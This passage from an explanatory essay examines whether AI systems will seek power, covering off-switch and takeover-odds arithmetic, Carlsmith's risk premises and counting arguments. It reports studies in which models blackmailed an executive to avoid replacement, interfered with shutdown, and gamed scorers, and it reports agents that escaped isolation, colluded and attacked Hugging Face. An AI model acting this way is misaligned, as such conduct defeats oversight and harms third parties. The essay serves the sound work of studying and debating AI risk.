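| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Let a reliable human decide | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

The robot does best by leaving the off switch alone, even if nobody has programmed it to obey, because the human will use the switch only when the robot's action is bad.

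Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong call with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.6(1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.4*e* × (−10) = 6 − 10*e*.

At an error rate of 40% this falls to 2, the same as acting immediately, and beyond that the robot does better by ignoring the human. More generally, if the robot gives its action a probability *p* of being good, deferring beats acting only when the human's error rate *e* is less than 1 − *p*. A robot that is 95% sure its action is good will defer only to someone who is wrong less than 5% of the time. A robot that is completely sure gains nothing by deferring to a perfect judge and loses by deferring to anyone who makes mistakes.

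An AI's incentive to defer to people is weakest when it is most confident, even if it is wrong. Learning more about people can also remove the uncertainty that made it defer. Not every kind of uncertainty gives an AI a reason to defer. An AI that wants paperclips may be very unsure how to make them, but it has no reason to let people veto its plans unless it thinks their judgment will lead to more paperclips.

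The robot must also value the information it would gain from the human's decision. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, cites Good's theorem, that free information never makes an expected utility maximizer worse off. An AI that isn't an expected utility maximizer might not value information in this way. Such incoherence, which weakens one argument for power-seeking, could therefore also weaken this argument for deference.

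### The odds of success

Even an AI with a long-term goal and no wish to defer has to compare a takeover attempt with its alternatives. Suppose that success is worth 100 to it, failure 0, and continued cooperation 60. It should then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 60%. If cooperation is worth 95, the chance must be above 95%. But if the AI expects its developers to replace it soon, cooperation might be worth only 5, and any chance above 5% would be enough.

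Carlsmith breaks the decision down similarly but also considers what the AI would have to do to gain power. His example is an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system, with about a 50% chance of getting away with it. Whether the theft is rational for her depends on how much she likes her present job, how much she wants the money if it means abandoning her normal life and going into hiding, how strongly she objects to lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught.

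These can all change an AI's calculation. In the example with cooperation worth 60, suppose the AI dislikes deception enough to lower the value of success from 100 to 80. The chance of success it would need to justify seizing power rises from 60% to 75%. If it also fears the consequences of failure enough to lower the value of failure from 0 to −100, the required chance rises to about 89%. Developers can therefore reduce the danger by changing what an AI wants or by changing its options, and neither has to work perfectly. Societies use both approaches to prevent theft, teaching children that stealing is wrong and locking doors.

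Carlsmith thinks that much of the classic writing on AI risk, and some of his own earlier work, moved too quickly from "power would be useful" to "the AI will seek it". That inference is much easier to justify for an AI that could take over the world in many different ways with almost no risk. Such an AI needn't worry about failure and can probably find a route that doesn't violate its scruples, so even a slight preference for being in charge would be enough to motivate a takeover.

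Carlsmith considers it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligence would be powerful enough to take over on its own, especially if AI improves very quickly. But it would arrive in a world that already contained many slightly weaker AIs, some of them working on security and oversight. Those AIs would help only if they stayed on people's side. They could join a takeover, or several could independently stop following instructions. Carlsmith thinks people may well avoid creating a single all-powerful AI, but that it will be much harder to avoid relying on the good behavior of AIs that could take over together.

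### Near-absolute power

Tarsney reached a similar conclusion by asking what we could predict about an agent if we knew nothing about its final goals. He modeled the agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. The agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over those outcomes. If one position expands this range in every direction compared with another, an expected utility maximizer with randomly generated goals will almost certainly choose the position with the wider range.

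Real choices rarely look like that, because gaining one ability usually means giving up another. Tarsney proved that without more information about the agent's goals, no measure of power can both rank every pair of options and predict which one the agent is more likely to choose. For example, an agent might have two options for influencing which of ten outcomes occurs. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4, with each of the rest at 1/12.

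An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster prefers the first option, which rules out the disaster. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second option, which gives it a 1/4 chance of success instead of 1/9. Ranking the two options by power therefore can't predict both agents' choices.

The problem largely disappears near absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximizer can do better than having absolute power, and having almost that much is nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more informative about AIs with a real chance of near-absolute power than about AIs in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people face rivals and costs. An agent that already expects an excellent result from cooperation might still decline to seek such power.

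More power for one agent also doesn't always mean less for another. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking, which gives each of them absolute power over the pizza. Conflict starts when they want different toppings and stop giving way. His theorems don't determine how often an AI and humanity would be in that position.

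### Six premises

Carlsmith tried to quantify the overall danger in a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He divided the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents that plan | 65% |
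| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% |
| This grows into the full disempowerment of humanity | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

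The reviewers' estimates ranged from 0.00002%, by Thorstad, to above 77%, by Nate Soares of MIRI. Each estimate is the product of the probabilities given to the premises, so Soares must have considered every premise more than 77% likely, including the two that Carlsmith put at 40%. Thorstad must have put at least one premise below 8%.

In his later paper, Thorstad objects mainly to the premises about alignment difficulty and power-seeking. He accepts that training will leave some flaws in an AI's goals, since even an AI that valued green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned. But he doubts that those flaws will be large enough to make an AI willing to disempower humanity to get what it wants.

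## Whether training produces AI systems that seek power

The size of those flaws depends on how developers train their systems. Developers of today's leading models first train a neural network to predict huge amounts of text, then adjust it with reinforcement learning, often using people's ratings of its answers as the reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) describes three steps by which this could produce an AI that seeks power.

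The argument from Ngo and colleagues starts with reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers didn't want. In one early experiment, people rewarded a robotic claw when it appeared to grab a ball. The claw learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which made it look as if it had grabbed the ball. Ngo and colleagues expect such tricks to get harder to catch once models know that they are in training and can predict what their supervisors will notice. GPT-4 already answered 85% of a set of questions correctly on topics such as its own architecture and training. Penalizing the misbehavior that people catch may then teach a model to misbehave in ways they won't notice.

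Next, the model develops goals of its own, and some of them are wrong. Researchers trained an agent to open boxes in a game where keys were scarce. When they later made keys plentiful, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. A mistaken goal could also apply widely. For example, OpenAI trained a language model to follow instructions in English, and it followed them in French too. If human raters often reward false answers that sound right, a model might learn to aim at convincing people, whatever the subject. And because many tasks involve gathering resources, training might reinforce that behavior until the model pursues resources for their own sake. Power would then be one of its final goals, a route to danger distinct from instrumental convergence.

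In the last step, the model seeks power because power would help it achieve its mistaken goal. A model that thinks only about the present would act on that goal during training, and training would correct it. One that plans further ahead would behave well until people deployed it, since good behavior would earn their trust and keep training from changing its goals. This step takes instrumental convergence as a premise, so the paper adds little support for that thesis. It does propose how broad, mistaken goals could arise, though Ngo and colleagues acknowledged that many of their concepts were still abstract or informal.

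*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that reinforcement learning rewards results and so strengthens whatever kind of reasoning produces them, and that in capable models this reasoning tends to lead to gathering resources and staying in operation.

### Counting the goals that fit

Many different goals could produce the same behavior in training. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramár (2023) considered all the goals for which an agent's behavior in training would have been optimal. They assumed that the agent learns one of these goals at random, then asked how many would lead it to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

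The agent's training doesn't cover the new situation, so any assignment of rewards to the states ahead fits the training equally well. The agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, but if it carries on, it can return to another state repeatedly and receive that state's reward each time. Let V be the expected number of visits, with later visits discounted. Suppose shutdown has a reward of 5, the other state has a reward of 2, and V is 2. Shutting down is then better, by 5 to 4. If the two rewards are swapped, carrying on is better, by 10 to 2.

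This works for any state where V is above 1. If there are *n* such states, the same counting as in Turner and Tadepalli's theorem implies that at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals favor avoiding shutdown.

The result allows for Turner's point in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a system trained with reward needn't have reward as its goal, since the system can learn any goal that fits its training. But as *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes, the result replaces one idealization with another. Krakovna and Kramár assume that the agent learns a goal, that this goal is drawn at random from the goals that fit, that there are finitely many states and actions, that no reward is negative, that the agent is patient, and that it can't get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training. The theorem also treats the shutdown state as new to the agent, so it doesn't cover an AI that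 developers have trained to accept that same shutdown.

The random draw is the most doubtful of these. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected that the same kind of counting would predict that neural networks always overfit, meaning that they memorize their training examples and fail on new ones. Suppose a network must learn a rule that gives a yes-or-no answer based on ten yes-or-no facts, and it trains on 1,000 of the 1,024 possible inputs. More than 16 million rules fit those 1,000 examples, but only one is also right about all of the other 24. If training picked one of these rules at random, the network would almost never generalize, yet real networks often do.

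Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether training might produce models that behave well only to gain power later. One argument in the report is that training pushes a model toward the nearest goal that earns the maximum reward, and that a goal that motivates scheming may well be nearby because there are so many of them. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% if people use ordinary methods to train goal-directed AIs that are sophisticated enough to scheme.

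The main reply to Belrose and Pope, made by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and others, is that they should have counted a network's parameter settings instead of the rules those settings produce. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the network's behavior. Far more settings produce simple rules than complicated ones, so counting settings predicts that networks will generalize. This defends counting as a method, but not Krakovna and Kramár's assumption that every goal consistent with training is equally likely. To show that training favors power-seeking, someone would have to show that a large share of the parameter settings that do well in training produce goals that lead to it, and nobody knows how to measure that share for a large model.

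### Competition between AIs

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that evolution requires only that things vary, that later generations keep some traits of earlier ones, and that some variants spread more than others. AI systems meet all three conditions, because companies build many versions, base new ones on old ones, and copy whichever do best. Competing companies and armies also have reason to hand more decisions to AIs and supervise them less. After many rounds, the most common systems could be those that are good at gaining influence and hard to remove, even if none had learned that power is useful.

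Hendrycks's argument partly answers LeCun and Zador, who argued that AI has no survival instinct because it never went through natural selection. But people do much of the selecting among AI systems, and selection by people can favor friendliness, as it did in dogs. Customers will avoid an AI that is known to lie or resist being switched off. The argument is strongest for traits that buyers can't detect, or that they tolerate because their competitors do.

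### Understanding a goal and acting on it

Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about advanced AI from mistakes like the key collector's, because very simple systems make them. He expects the range of likely mistakes to narrow as systems train on more of the world, just as it does in people. An AI would be willing to disempower humanity only if it gave that harm far too little weight or had another goal that outweighed it.

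Thorstad tested the idea on a thought experiment by Russell, in which people ask a superintelligent AI to cure cancer as quickly as possible and it gives everyone tumors so that it can run more trials. He asked GPT-4o, which was no longer among the best models, whether it would do this. It refused and explained that the aim was to save lives without causing needless harm. It understood this without being told, which counts against the old idea that an AI would follow its instructions literally even when the result would be disastrous.

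But the model was only answering a question about what it would do. Yudkowsky (2026), in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, argued that the part of an AI that talks and apologizes to people doesn't seem to control the part that does the work. He compared it to Schulenburg, the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who passed on reassurances that he probably believed and learned of the invasion only hours before it began. Yudkowsky based this view on his use of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. An analogy can't establish that a network has two such parts, but researchers can check whether models act as they say they would.

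### Blackmail and shutdown tests

*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study, tested 16 leading models from several developers in invented scenarios. In one, a model handled a company's email and had instructions to promote American competitiveness. It learned from the messages that an executive with different priorities was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, the blackmail stopped.

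That is roughly what the instrumental account predicts, but another result fits it less well. Some models still turned to blackmail when the researchers assured them that the replacement would share their goal, which should have given them much less reason to resist it. They may have valued their own survival somewhat, or simply continued the story as seemed expected. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to prevent the replacement. Claude Opus 4 also blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, compared with only 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being tested. This makes it hard to infer from such scenarios how often a model would resort to blackmail in ordinary use.

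Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested resistance to shutdown more directly that year. Models worked through simple math problems, and partway through, they received a warning that asking for the next problem would lead to the computer shutting down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade also instructed it to allow itself to be shut down, it still interfered in 7 of 100.

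Two Google DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. When they repeated the test with instructions that clearly put complying with shutdown ahead of finishing the problems, o3 stopped interfering. So most of the original result probably reflects a model trying too hard to finish its task. Palisade later found that some newer models, including Grok 4, sometimes interfered even when explicitly told not to. Still, a model that disables an off switch to finish its math problems behaves much like Russell's coffee robot, whether or not it has misread its instructions.

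A more recent finding concerns goal preservation, which was on both Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists. In October 2026 Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for deception, reported that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without being prompted to, about how its actions in training will shape future models. Ngo and colleagues' last step requires this kind of reasoning, although GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that a model with bad goals could protect them in the same way.

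### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest body of evidence from outside an invented scenario comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing models on cybersecurity tasks, many of which were impossible to solve by permitted means. About 1,200 AI agents bypassed the limits meant to keep them apart and began helping one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They used an AI system to label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest period, and an agent could have several motives.

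| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning how the test scored their work, or getting access to the scorer | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. By the AI's estimate, understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the 100. The agents already had a way to get the answers but wrongly believed the scorer would disqualify them for their method. Wanting a good score is an unsurprising result of training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as a natural hypothesis about what models learn, because it is a simple goal that requires no unnecessary instrumental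 reasoning.

The agents' pursuit of resources looks instrumental. Nobody had asked them to collect credentials, and two thirds of the sample wanted credentials or infrastructure they could use for other things. The agents also met several of Carlsmith's conditions for power-seeking, since they made plans that involved gaining access and some pursued them for days. But their interest was limited. The agent that coordinated much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to its own task, and seemed to lose interest when others found no connection. When Hugging Face locked out the agents that were still running, some just waited or told the others that their access no longer worked.

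There is much less sign of self-preservation. Some agents ended their own runs, or took a serious risk of ruining them, so that others could learn how the scoring worked. One that still had a very large budget hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Many of the volunteers believed they had already lost any chance of passing, so they had little reason to continue. Another agent, though, backed out of an experiment because the risk to its own task seemed greater than the benefit. The agent that had started the message board passed its notes to a newer one with the same task and more time left. Bostrom had allowed for something like this when he wrote that software that can be copied may care little about the survival of any one copy.

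However, the goal of scoring well on their own tasks doesn't explain all of the agents' generosity. They often shared discoveries that didn't improve their own scores, and described this as helping their "peers" or the "collective". One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this.

The transcripts also bear on the disagreement between Thorstad and Yudkowsky. Many agents recognized that the attack was out of bounds, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases where an agent considered alerting people, but none of them did. However, one agent refused to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, which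 the agent that proposed the plan accepted. So the models' scruples had some effect on what they did, but much less than GPT-4o's answer about cancer suggests.

People have drawn very different conclusions from the incident. Wijk and colleagues, who include Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR, concluded that the agents wanted to increase their group's general capabilities, often without a clear idea of how the attack would help. They did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) includes the incident among the events of the year since Yudkowsky and Soares published their book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. It emphasizes that swarms of agents had acquired resources, investigated their own mortality and sacrificed themselves for others.

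In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) criticized using the thesis to explain the attack. Arepo thinks the thesis may be too vaguely defined to have predicted anything, and that even its best interpretation predicts AI behavior poorly. This criticism is fair if people count an agent that tries to keep running and an agent that willingly stops as equally good confirmation. The thesis predicts behavior better once we know the agent's goal. An agent that wants a passing score has a reason to gather access, but no reason to keep running once it can no longer pass. But anyone who had predicted before July that the agents would protect themselves, simply because most goals require survival, would often have been wrong.

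### Seeking power with no chance of success

Carlsmith's and Tarsney's arguments suggest that an AI with poor odds of success would usually not seek power, but this protects people only if the AI can judge its odds. The attack casts doubt on that assumption, because many agents joined without a clear idea of what they would gain. *Misguided power-seeking* (Taylor, 2026) argued that reinforcement learning and the characters that models learn to play could give models a tendency to seek power that doesn't come from working out what power is good for. Such a model might be excellent at hacking, where it can easily check whether it has succeeded, but bad at judging whether a particular hack serves any larger plan.

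A model that can't recognize bad odds could carry out dangerous steps of a takeover plan that had no plausible chance of working. Taylor expects this risk to arrive earlier than the risk from AIs that seek power rationally, because it doesn't require an AI capable of taking over. Taylor therefore wants developers to put more effort into restricting what models can do, since bad odds won't deter such a model.
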